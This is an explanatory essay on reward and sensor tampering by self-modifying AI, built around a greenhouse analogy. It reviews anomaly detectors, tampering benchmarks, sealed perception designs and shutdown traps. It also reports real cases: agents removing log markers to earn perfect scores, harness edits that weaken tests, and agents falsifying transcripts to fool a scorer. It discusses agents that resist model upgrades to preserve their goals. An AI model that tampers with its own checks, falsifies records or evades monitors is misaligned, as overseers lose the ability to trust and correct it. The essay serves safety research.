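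The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has tried to turn this difference into a test. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding what normally explains good readings when there is no tampering, then checking whether the same explanation applies to a new case. The method would not require a list of possible tricks, but it would require a way to distinguish two mechanisms by looking inside the model. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses prime numbers to explain why an efficient way to do this may not always exist.

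The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and asks whether

*a*^*n* = *a* (mod *n*),

which means that *a*^*n* leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2^15 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 isn't prime. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

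The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a coincidence. Subtracting one from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

If *p* is a prime that doesn't divide *a*, then *a*^(*p* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, *a*^560 therefore leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, unless that prime divides *a*. Multiplying by *a* once more shows that *a*^561 and *a* have the same remainder for all three primes, including any that divide *a*. They then also have the same remainder when divided by 561.

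In the analogy, a prime corresponds to a greenhouse full of living plants, and passing the Fermat test corresponds to a good set of pictures. A Carmichael number corresponds to a greenhouse where tampering produces the same pictures. Somebody who knew only the Fermat test might use it to define "prime", then search for a large prime with some unusual property. If that property was rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search could easily return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to good pictures could return a plan that relies on tampering, and the predictive model might contain nothing that identified the tampering.

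Better tests for primes exist, such as the Rabin-Miller test, which checks the steps on the way to *a*^560. For *a* = 2, dividing 2^280 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2^140 leaves 67. Since 67^2 also leaves a remainder of 1, 67 is a square root of 1 in this arithmetic. When the divisor is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 can't be prime.

This partly supports ARC's hope. The ARC essay says its author knows of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms lead to the same result and nobody can efficiently tell them apart. But the claim that an efficient method always exists covers every possible computation, so failing to find exceptions is weak evidence for it. A method may also exist without any automatic way to find it. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had a reliable way to exclude Carmichael numbers. The essay's guess is about a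 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If the claim is false, reading the model's internal calculations more skillfully might not help. Training the model to answer honestly might not help either, because there might be no efficient procedure for it to learn. One of ARC's alternatives is to make sensors so hard to fool that doing the work honestly is easier. Another is to make accidental tampering very unlikely, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the system that proposes plans. A mind that builds a drying machine for a plastic plant presumably has some representation of what the machine is for, even if the model that predicts the pictures does not.

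### Detectors for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing such ideas on language models. In the simplest, a short program starts with a diamond in a vault. Lines of code then act as a robber and a protector, and three measurements check whether the contents are shiny, whether they are hard, and whether the vault's description includes a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a hard rock remains and passes the hardness check. The protector has rewritten the other two checks to give the expected answers, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

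A detector gets some simple examples in which the measurements are always right, and many harder ones in which they may be wrong. The harder examples have no labels showing which involve tampering. Roger and colleagues score the detector by the chance that it rates a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

One of their methods uses failed attempts at tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably gone wrong, so they train the detector to recognize what such cases look like inside the model. They hope it will then recognize successful tampering too. In the greenhouse, a detector could learn from plastic plants that fooled the camera but not the scale.

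| Collection | What the detector has to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods clearly beat simple ones |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really made its target profit | Some methods helped but were far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text met a condition that triggered edits to it | Some methods helped modestly |
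| Function correctness | Whether a program that passes its tests is correct | No method beat the simple ones |

For the first two collections, Roger and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of how close the best methods came to matching a detector trained with the true answers. The last two collections contain no cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence behind, which may help explain their weaker results. The researchers wrote the tampering themselves or generated it with other models, so no agent was trying to get past the detectors.

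A commenter on the LessWrong post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* raises a more basic doubt about whether people can build several robust measurements for most important tasks. Checking whether plants in a greenhouse are alive is fairly easy, since cameras, scales and gas meters can all provide evidence. It is much less clear which instruments could measure whether a digital person's life was going well.

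Later detectors have improved on some of this. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) trains several classifiers that agree on the simple examples but disagree confidently on some of the new ones. In the greenhouse, one classifier might learn to recognize living plants and another to recognize good pictures. The owners could then use a few inspected cases to tell which was which. Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using any of its unreliable measurements. But the method relies on an estimate of how often the two ideas give different answers, and on other tests it did badly when they differed less often than it assumed. This could be a problem here because successful tampering may be very rare until the mind begins to do it.

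Detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model have had mixed results, and one that works on one model may be useless on another. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests them on language models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. On questions about population, the detectors' average score was 0.909 for a Mistral model but 0.494, slightly worse than guessing, for a Meta model. On science questions, the averages were 0.524 for the Mistral model and 0.415 for the Meta model.

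Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) get much better scores with a different approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and measure how each change affects its answers. If a new answer depends on the same internal mechanism as a set of trusted answers, the changes should affect both in similar ways. A weak correlation between the effects suggests that the model used a different mechanism. The method scored at least 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including on models designed to hide the backdoor from other detectors.

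A backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, may be easier to isolate than tampering. A model that predicts the greenhouse's pictures would use much of the same knowledge about light and cameras for a living plant and a plastic one, so the correlation might stay high in both cases. The method also needs a set of answers that the owners trust. They could apply it to an outside model that stays fixed, but if a mind rewrote itself, they might have no trusted answers from its latest version.

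Even a very good detector becomes less reliable if the mind can practice against it. If the detector misses 2% of the plans that involve tampering, a mind that tried 1,000 such plans on a copy of it could expect about 20 to pass, and it would need only one. The owners could keep the detector secret and inspect the greenhouse in person after each failed attempt to deter guessing, but they could not prevent the mind from building its own detector and practicing on that.

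## Can perception be kept apart from the parts a mind may rewrite?

Even with signed images and outside cross-checks, the greenhouse mind still controls the software that identifies plants in the pictures. The owners could run that software on a computer the mind can't write to and give the mind only the results. This would protect the software fairly well, but it is much harder to protect what the results mean to a mind that keeps changing how it thinks.

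### A sealed path from camera to reward

In this design, the cameras send their signed images to a separate perception computer. A program there checks the signatures, finds each plant and estimates the probability that it is alive. The program is stored in read-only memory, so nobody can change it without replacing a chip. One cable takes the estimates directly to the locked reward. A second, one-way cable takes the images and estimates to the editable mind. This could be an optical fiber with a light source at the perception computer's end and a detector at the mind's end, so the mind would have nothing to transmit with.

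The verifier and its log sit on the perception side too. The verifier checks an attestation of the perception computer's code when the computer starts, and the log then records every image and estimate. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, recommend a similar log for AI agents that accepts only additions and is stored where the agent can't write. They point out that safe storage doesn't show that the log captured every event, or that a recorded action matches the one that took place. They therefore recommend recording each change where it takes effect and comparing the record with independent observations. In the greenhouse, the perception computer should write its own log entries instead of accepting reports from the mind.

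A strictly one-way link prevents the mind from aiming a camera or asking for a closer look at a leaf. The owners could add a return channel limited to a few commands, such as turning a camera by ten degrees. But each command would give the mind some influence over its pictures. Turning a camera ten degrees might bring a healthy plant into view of two cameras, so that it counts twice toward the reward.

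### Testing the design as a security monitor

Since the early 1970s, computer security engineers have set three requirements for a reference monitor, the part of a system that decides which programs may use which data. It must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to verify.

The locked reward meets the "every time" requirement because its only input cable comes from the perception computer. The rest of the mind doesn't meet it, since it can combine the estimates with its own memories, attach an extra camera, or run its own plant-recognition software on the images. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a more drastic way around a protected core. An agent that can't make itself more intelligent by editing its core may be able to build a second agent with a more powerful reasoning system, and it would have little reason to give that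 agent the same safety mechanisms.

Read-only memory prevents tampering by software, but the mind also has robot arms. Holtman considers an agent that earns reward for each paperclip a distant sensor counts. The count arrives in the input registers of the agent's computer, so the agent could make more paperclips, alter the sensor, or change the registers directly. Holtman would surround the sensor and the computer with burglar alarms and set the reward at each step to

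*R* = min(*M*, count) − *β* × *B* × breach.

Here *M* caps the reward for paperclips, and *B* is the most the agent could ever earn under that cap. "Breach" is 1 if an alarm goes off and 0 otherwise, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the greenhouse mind is 99% sure it can get past the alarms. If *β* is 200, its expected penalty is 0.01 × 200 × *B* = 2*B*, twice the most it could gain. If it finds a better method and becomes 99.9% sure, the expected penalty falls to 0.2*B*, and tampering may be worthwhile. Raising *β* would help, but Holtman warns that a very high penalty could lead the agent to divert resources to defending the alarmed areas, which might endanger bystanders.

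Holtman's backup is a trap. The owners put a button in another alarmed area, with a smaller penalty for entering, and offer more reward for pressing it than any other tampering could earn. An agent that learns to fool the alarms should go there first, and pressing the button shuts it down. The trap works only if the agent ignores the shutdown when planning, so Holtman gives it a world model that leaves the shutdown out. But a mind that could edit its world model might put the shutdown back in.

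The size requirement causes the most trouble. People can verify a program that only checks signatures and copies numbers, and Rousseau and colleagues' computer-checked proof about a sensor readout covered something nearly as simple. A plant recognizer is usually a neural network with millions of parameters, and nobody has a formal definition of a living plant to verify it against. The owners can make the sealed program smaller by giving it less to do, but then the mind has to do more of the interpretation.

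| What the sealed program delivers | Can people verify the program? | What the mind can still distort |
|---|---|---|
| Signed pixel values | Yes, with a proof | Everything that the pixels stand for |
| The number of leafy green shapes | Partly, with tests | Which shapes are living plants |
| The probability that each plant is alive | Only with tests, which may miss rare errors | The scene in front of the cameras |

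### Why raw readings are not enough

An image from bench 7 might consist of 12 million numbers, none of which shows by itself whether the plant is alive. Pictures of the same plant at noon and at dusk differ in almost every number, while pictures of a living plant and a good plastic one may differ in very few. A program needs information about light, leaves and plastic to determine which differences matter. A record that a robot arm swapped the pots last night would also help.

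In a capable mind, the knowledge needed to interpret pixels sits in the world model, which is also the part the mind most needs to improve. If the owners seal only the pixels, the locked reward can't reliably distinguish a plastic plant from a living one. If they let the reward use the world model, the locked reward then depends on a component that keeps changing.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of pictures

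*Model-based Utility Functions*, a 2012 paper by Bill Hibbard, proposes to make that connection deliberately. The agent works out the most probable model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then calculates its utility from the state of the world in that model, rather than from its latest observation. Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his dogs while they were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they really were content. He also notes that watching a film changes his beliefs about a make-believe world, not the real one.

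In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent can observe two of three hidden yes-or-no variables and earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations, as Ring and Orseau's agents could with the delusion box. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them takes an unexpected value 1% of the time. The agent doesn't overwrite its observations, because it would then miss these exceptions and guess less accurately.

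A simpler case gives a sense of the cost of looking away. Suppose a single hidden switch has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. An agent that knows the switch's position and then stops watching has a

(1 + 0.98^*n*) / 2

chance of still being right after *n* steps. That is about 91% after 10 steps, 68% after 50 and 51% after 200.

This agent earns its points by being accurate, though, while the greenhouse mind earns its points when it believes the plants are alive. An agent that updates its beliefs consistently can't expect new evidence to push them in a direction it has chosen, so the mind can't simply arrange to believe this. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the plant on bench 7 is alive. If it takes a clear look, it has a 40% chance of becoming sure the plant is alive and a 60% chance of becoming sure it is dead, so its average belief is still 40%. If it tapes a photograph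 of a healthy plant over the lens, it knows why the picture looks healthy, and its belief stays at 40%. To expect a higher number, it has to make the plant more likely to be alive, for example by watering it.

The argument depends on the mind remembering the photograph. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later account of Hibbard's proposal, explains that this kind of utility has to depend on the agent's entire history, because the model does. A mind that can rewrite its memories could tape up the photograph, delete the memory, and then believe that the plant was thriving. If it judged this plan beforehand with the model it had at the time, it would see no gain, since that model would still put the plant's chances at 40%. But a mind that only wanted its future reward to be high would have a reason to do it.

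Hibbard shows that particular agents avoid self-delusion, not that a broad class of agents does. The designers must also describe what they want before they know what the agent's model will look like. They might specify "living tomato plant" with text and pictures, and the agent would look for something in its model that matches. It might find nothing, and any match it does find may change as the model changes. Hibbard also notes an exception for completely predictable worlds, where an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe.

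The model also has to be accurate. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding itself, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### The same belief, read backwards

Changes in the world model create a problem even if every belief is accurate. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that list the same belief in opposite orders. Suppose the greenhouse mind's old model puts "alive" first, and the locked reward adds up the first number for all 40 plants. After an upgrade, the new model puts "dead" first, so the reward adds up the numbers for "dead" instead.

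| What the mind believes about each plant | Old format | Hourly reward | New format | Hourly reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% likely to be alive | (0.9, 0.1) | 36 | (0.1, 0.9) | 4 |
| 90% likely to be dead | (0.1, 0.9) | 4 | (0.9, 0.1) | 36 |

The upgrade cuts the mind's reward from 36 points an hour to 4, although the plants, the cameras and the mind's beliefs have not changed. If the mind chooses its actions by the reward it expects under the new format, it can restore the reward to 36 by turning off the irrigation. Everitt and colleagues note that such a change in format can happen without tampering, since ordinary further training can also change how a model represents its beliefs.

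If the model uses only two numbers, the owners can repair the damage by swapping them back. A real model may use thousands of unlabeled numbers, and a better model may divide the world up differently. It might replace "alive" with separate categories for healthy plants, dormant plants, and wilted plants that would recover if watered. Rearranging the numbers then can't settle whether a dormant plant should earn a point, so somebody has to decide what the owners would have wanted.

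Everitt and colleagues ask what an agent would do about this and give two answers, claims 8 and 9. In both, they assume that the reward component is fixed and that the world model is private, meaning that it affects the outside world only through the agent's actions.

The agent in Claim 8 considers how its future versions will behave. It may have a reason to preserve its present model, because a later version with a different model could pursue something else. It could also protect its goal by updating the reward component to match the new model, but the lock prevents this. A locked reward may therefore make the mind reluctant to learn. If it can't be sure that the reward component will interpret an improved model correctly, it may prefer to keep the old one despite its mistakes.

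Claim 9 describes an agent that plans as if its present model will govern all its future decisions. It has no reason to influence its later model, so it neither resists upgrades nor seeks them out. This makes it easier for people to correct, but it won't protect itself from their mistakes. If an engineer installed the reversed format, such a mind would let it happen and might then start killing plants.

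The privacy assumption is easy to break. Everitt and colleagues observe that if others can see an agent's reward component, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The same applies to the world model. If the owners inspect it and shut the mind down when they dislike what they find, the model affects the world by being read, and the mind has a reason to make it look good. Inspection may still be worthwhile, but the owners can't rely on claim 9 to show that the mind will leave its model alone.

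Even if both assumptions hold, the reward component has to read the mind's beliefs correctly, or the mind could get a high reward by reaching beliefs that the component misreads. The beliefs also have to contain the relevant information. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict observations needs to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal it. If nobody will ever touch, weigh or cut the plant on bench 7, training does little to make the model represent whether the plant is plastic.

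### Freeze the senses, or have someone approve the upgrades

The owners can avoid drift by freezing both the perception program and the part of the world model that the reward uses, but the mind then can't improve those senses or adapt them to new conditions. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the risk with very simple simulated creatures. Populations of controllers with only 20 parameters evolved to find food using a signal that showed the food's direction. Halfway through, the signal's left and right switched places. Populations that had stopped evolving followed it the wrong way and spent less than 1% of their time near the food. Populations that kept evolving recovered in all three runs and did better than a controller that always pushed in the best fixed direction, which spent about 40% of its time near the food.

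Three runs are very few, and these controllers changed through mutation and selection rather than by editing themselves. But a greenhouse could easily face a similar change, for example if someone installed a camera that produces mirror images or replaced white lamps with purple ones that make every leaf look black.

If the owners allow upgrades instead, somebody has to approve them. An outside party can test each new version on plants that people have inspected. If the new version makes no mistakes on 500 randomly chosen plants, the owners can be about 95% confident that it makes mistakes on fewer than 0.6% of similar plants. This estimate doesn't cover things unlike the tested plants, which the mind can still put on the bench.

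Old test results can also mislead when conditions change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that must check for permission before acting. Some versions saved time by reusing an earlier permission, which was safe under the original rules. The researchers then changed the rules so a permission could lapse without those programs detecting it. When the system chose among versions by their old test scores, it kept using unsafe programs in 22 of 48 runs, even though it had a correct one stored each time. Retesting the stored programs under the new rules fixed all 48 runs on the original tests, but three still failed on tests that the researchers had composed separately.

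Rejecting a bad upgrade may not help either, if the current version is also bad. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed their tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while restoring the original made them all safe. In the greenhouse, the original perception program may be the one that fails under purple lamps, so the owners would have to retest it before using it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend pausing the system if no version passes. That is reasonable for a greenhouse, but a digital person whose perception was paused would be blind until somebody approved a repair.

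An outside party that looks at one change at a time may also miss a harmful combination. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that makes a test accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to alter files, then turns off the approval that the tool needed. No single step clearly shows that the agent has escaped control, but together the steps weaken the checks and give the agent more power.

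The earlier version of the mind has an advantage over outsiders, because it knows what its own beliefs mean. It can run the old and new models on the same images and would quickly notice that 0.9 had become 0.1. If it is the kind of agent in claim 8, it also wants to preserve that meaning. But it has to judge a version that may be more capable than itself, and small errors can accumulate. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of permanently shifting the meaning of "alive", the chance that the original meaning survives 100 upgrades is

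0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

Comparing each version with the original, instead of with the previous one, would make gradual drift easier to spot, but it wouldn't remove the more basic limits on a mind's ability to check itself.

Requiring a proof before each upgrade, as a Gödel machine does, would avoid relying on anyone's judgment of that upgrade. A proof can work well for a change of format. Suppose the old model reports (*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a plant is alive, and the new model reports (1 − *p*, *p*). A program that swaps the two numbers restores the old format for every possible *p*. But a better plant recognizer has to disagree with the old one about some images, so a proof that the two always agree would rule out any improvement. Proving that the new one is right where they disagree would require a formal definition of a living plant, which nobody has.

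The owners will probably need all three methods. They can ask for proofs about signatures, cables and formats, use the earlier version to find changes in meaning, and have people test whether the new version recognizes living plants. The tests by people will remain the weakest of the three, and they give whoever runs them considerable power over the mind. If the mind is a digital person, somebody else would be deciding how they are allowed to see.

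### What self-improving software has done to its own checks

Some AI agents already rewrite their harness, the software around the language model that selects what information the model receives, carries out its commands and checks the results. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews cases in which self-improving systems weakened the tests they had to pass, deleted logs or saved unsafe rules in their own memory. It advises developers to keep grading programs and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach.

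The Darwin Gödel Machine version that earned a perfect score by removing its log markers shows that a protected check can still fail if its evidence isn't protected. According to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), the agents could not edit the process that stored versions and chose which ones to develop further. They couldn't edit the checker either, but its evidence passed through code they could rewrite. A greenhouse with a sealed reward and an editable plant counter would have the same weakness.

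A later audit suggests that this was not an isolated case. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, classify each harmful edit by what the affected code does and by which duty it breaks. The code may run a version of the agent, evaluate it, select versions, record results or pass material on to later versions. The seven duties are as follows:

- measurements must support the conclusions that people draw from them;
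- records must match what happened;
- the system must follow the required procedures;
- actions must stay within their permissions;
- protected files must stay intact;
- each result must name its true source;
- nothing required may be missing.

In one example, two lines in a long and otherwise harmless edit replace the agent's accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. This fault in the recording code breaks the duty to keep records that match what happened.

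Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna to search for such edits in published runs of four self-improving systems. They also included ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace rather than its own harness.

| System | Steps with at least one finding | Average findings in the final best agent's ancestry | Where findings were concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Not available | Running versions (42%) |
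| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 | Running versions (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 | Evaluation (38%) |

In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten steps were still present after 80 to 100 steps. A bad edit approved early can therefore become part of every later version.

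The rates are uncertain. To test Luna, the auditor, Wang and colleagues had another model plant tampering in real edits, along with harmless changes that served the same apparent purpose. Luna found about 75% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless changes. If a step contained ten harmless changes and errors were independent, Luna would raise at least one false alarm about 48% of the time. Ordinary changes are probably easier to recognize as harmless than the ones in the test, and the low rate for AFlow suggests that Luna did not flag everything. The definition of tampering also doesn't depend on intent or on whether the edit improved the agent's score, so the figures include careless mistakes. They show that changes which undermine a system's checks are common, but not that the agents were trying to cheat.

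An incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, gives better evidence of intent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents thought and did. In roughly 7% of them, some recorded commands differed from the commands that ran. The agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up that check.

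METR found only small-scale falsification. In one test, the transcript shows a command to print one word, followed by a different word as the output. The agents also looked for ways to rewrite earlier entries, but METR found no sign that they had succeeded by July 13, when its study period ended. It could not rule out more careful falsification that its search missed. The transcripts still showed the steps agents took to set up the deception, so a reader who knew what to look for could find them. The false entries were already false when the system wrote them, which is why Gertler and colleagues would compare even an unalterable log with independent observations.

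These cases only partly resemble a mind that edits its own senses. Removing the markers misled an outside checker, not the agent, and most of the audit's categories also concern what other programs learn about the agent. The July agents come a little closer. Their method let them see only the output that the transcript recorded, so they received the same false output. But they had arranged it themselves and knew it was false.

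The closest parallel may be in self-improving agents, which already edit the filters that control how much of a program's output reaches their language model. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a new filter could remove an error message that another new part of the harness needs. In experiments they review, agents that rewrote every part of their harness at once did worse on new tasks than they had with the original harness. Shah and Kathrotia recommend changing one part at a time and then testing the parts together, which would also be a sensible way to upgrade the greenhouse mind's vision.

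## What can a mind verify about its own inputs from the inside?

The greenhouse owners can check the mind's cameras and upgrades from outside. It is harder for a mind to check whether its own observations are true, because whoever runs its computer, or an earlier version of itself, may already have changed the memories and software it uses to check.

### Telling a dream from waking life

Edelman (2011), in *Regarding reality*, asks what experiment could show a person whether they are awake, dreaming or living in a simulation. He argues that any such test has to be statistical. People can recognize something as bizarre only by comparing it with a stored record of what is normal, and whatever produces the false experience may also be able to change that record.

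Suppose the greenhouse mind remembers that the humidity averages 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and today's reading is 80%. The reading is

(80 − 60) / 5 = 4

standard deviations above normal, which is a good reason to suspect the sensor. If somebody changes the remembered average to 78%, the same reading is only 0.4 standard deviations above normal, and the mind will see nothing odd about it.

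The mind could sign its baseline, but an intruder with unlimited access could replace the key that checks the signature, or leave the baseline and key alone and change the result of the check from "tampered" to "fine". Edelman adds that people have to be aware of the problem to guard against it, and that in a dream they may not be. Similarly, an edit that made the greenhouse mind less suspicious could keep it from ever running the check.

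Noticing something strange would not prove outside interference either. Edelman gives three possible explanations for an apparent miracle: interference from outside, gaps in the observer's knowledge of physics, and a world that doesn't follow consistent laws. In the greenhouse, a burst pipe might explain the 80% humidity.

### Keys that an attacker can change

Edelman doubts that cryptography can help, mainly because of a theorem from *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security* (Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, 2004). According to the theorem, no device can, in general, be secure against an attacker who can change its secret key by applying any function that a computer can feasibly calculate.

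Suppose a chip holds a 256-bit key that an attacker can overwrite but can't read. The attacker sets the first bit to 0 and asks the chip for a signature. If the signature is still valid, the bit was already 0. If it isn't, the bit was 1, and the attacker changes it back. After repeating this for all 256 bits, the attacker knows the whole key.

Edelman writes that Gennaro and colleagues show that security is possible if, and only if, the device can destroy itself and has access to public data that nobody can tamper with. For example, the chip could check its memory before each use and erase everything if the check fails. Each time an attacker tested a random bit, there would be a 50% chance of destroying the key, so the key would have a 1 in 2^256 chance of surviving all 256 tests. For this check, the manufacturer could sign the contents of the memory and build its public key into fixed circuits.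 If the public key were in ordinary memory, the attacker could replace the contents, the signature and the public key together, and the check would pass.

Edelman thinks these conditions make the solution useless to a dreamer, since whatever produces the dream might be able to alter any part of it. The greenhouse mind is in a better position because it can edit its own software, but not necessarily the circuits of a separate chip. The theorem therefore supports putting the check in fixed hardware that the robot arms can't reach.

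The need for self-destruction is more worrying for a digital person. The chip should erase a key without harming the person, but an attacker could still cut the person off from every authenticated input by tampering with the chip once.

### Hardware that is hard to copy

Edelman also considers physically unclonable functions, or PUFs. A PUF's response to each challenge depends on small physical details of the device containing it. When a memory chip powers up, for instance, its cells settle into a pattern of zeros and ones that looks random to an outsider but depends closely on how that particular chip was made.

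Edelman suggests that a human brain is idiosyncratic enough to work like a physically unclonable function (PUF), with some of the mind's processes checking others. He speculates that this may be why people feel like the same person after sleep or anesthesia. An intruder might then have to alter the dynamics of the entire brain to change a single memory without being noticed. But a PUF offers no protection if the adversary can get inside the device, and Edelman admits that nobody can rule this out.

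Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) would probably help a digital person less than a biological one. A program can behave identically on two computers, so the physical quirks that a PUF measures belong to the computer, not the person. A PUF could reveal that somebody had moved the person to a different machine, but only if the software that checked its responses had not been tampered with.

### The cost of a consistent lie

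Edelman's more hopeful argument is that changing one belief without detection may require changing many others. Suppose the greenhouse mind replaced a dead tomato plant last week, and an intruder wants it to believe that the original plant survived. The intruder has to change the memory of the dead plant, the record of the robot arm's movements, the order for a new seedling and the sudden drop in the pot's weight. If each belief affects five others, and each of those affects five more, a single change could affect

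5 + 25 + 125 = 155

beliefs within three steps. Some problems of this kind grow so quickly with the size of the mind that no realistic computer could solve them.

Edelman concludes that people should treat a statistically significant oddity as possible evidence of manipulation. Otherwise, they should take reality at face value, though they can never be certain it is real.

This argument gives a digital person only limited protection. The intruder doesn't have to make all 155 changes if it can edit the mind's sense that something is wrong. Edelman notes that whoever runs a digital simulation could also pause it and work out the necessary changes before restarting it. The easiest method may be to restore an old backup, whose beliefs already fit together. A person restored to last Tuesday would find nothing missing from their memory and would need outside information to discover the real date.

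### When the intruder is the mind itself

A self-modifying mind has the access that Edelman's intruder has, at least to its own software. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, study what this implies for a program that can read and rewrite all of its own code. The program has three parts. A simulator, *f*, runs a copy of a program for at most *T* steps, an evaluator, *V*, judges the result, and an editor, *M*, rewrites the code. Together they form

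*g* = *M* ∘ *V* ∘ *f*,

which means that the simulator runs first and the editor last. A standard theorem in the theory of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that there is a program *ω* which behaves exactly like *g*(*ω*). In effect, *ω* can apply all three parts to its own code.

The editor can change every part of the code, including any safety rule written there. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that nothing inside such a program can guarantee that the rule will remain intact, so whatever enforces it must be outside the area that the program can write to. They also prove that no general procedure can determine whether an edit is an improvement. Their program therefore evaluates only the first *T* steps, so it could accept an edit that does harm at step *T* + 1.

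A mind that could remove its checks might still keep them. Most people could take the battery out of their smoke alarm, but they leave it in because they want to know about fires.

### Would a mind choose to keep its checks?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* shows when an agent would choose to keep its goals. It compares three agents that differ in how they judge a possible edit.

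| Agent | How it judges an edit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have afterwards | It adopts a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | By its present goals, as if it would go on acting the same way | It sees no difference between edits, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | By its present goals, allowing for how the edited version would act | It makes only edits that are harmless by its present goals |

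The result for the realistic agent assumes that its first version acts optimally. The proof then works one step at a time. An edit that would make a later version choose a worse action is worth less by the agent's present goals, so an optimal agent doesn't make it. Every later version therefore acts as well as the first would have, at least in the situations that actually arise.

The proof doesn't cover a check on the senses, which is different from a goal. It assumes that the agent's edits to itself don't affect what it will observe, which the paper calls mainly a technical assumption. A mind that can rewrite its own vision software breaks this assumption. The paper also notes that its result does not rule out a chess-playing agent changing the chess program to report a win.

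Whether a realistic agent would keep its checks depends on what it wants and how dangerous it thinks the world is. Suppose checking signatures uses electricity that would otherwise keep one more of the greenhouse's 40 plants alive each year. The mind thinks that without the checks, there is a 10% chance each year that a competitor will send false images of healthy plants and all 40 will die. The expected loss is 0.1 × 40 = 4 plants, so a mind that wants living plants should keep the checks. If it puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is 0.4 plants, and it should drop the checks. A mind that wants only pictures of living plants has no reason to keep the checks at any probability, since the false images would satisfy it.

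A long quiet period could therefore be dangerous, because the mind might come to see its checks as a waste. The paper gives a similar warning about exploration. Agents need to explore to correct their mistakes, but exploring usually lowers the reward they expect, so a realistic agent may edit itself to stop exploring.

Real minds also make mistakes when choosing among edits. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to a small amount *ε*. The agent discounts the future, so a loss of *L* that begins *t* − 1 steps from now counts as only *γ*^(*t* − 1) × *L* today, where *γ* is slightly below 1. An edit that seems to cost at most *ε* today can therefore cost as much as

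*ε* / *γ*^(*t* − 1)

later. For example, let *γ* be 0.99 and *ε* be 0.01. The most the agent could ever earn from any point onward is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The possible loss starts at 0.01, grows to about 1.5 after 500 steps, and reaches the full 100 after roughly 920.

Tětek and colleagues find that mistaken beliefs don't cause this decline in an agent that otherwise chooses perfectly. The agent may do badly from the beginning, but it doesn't get worse by editing itself, because it never makes an edit it believes is harmful. The paper's results are for worst cases, and its model leaves out any chance for people to correct the agent. Still, the results suggest that a mind shouldn't rely on its good intentions to preserve its checks through thousands of edits.

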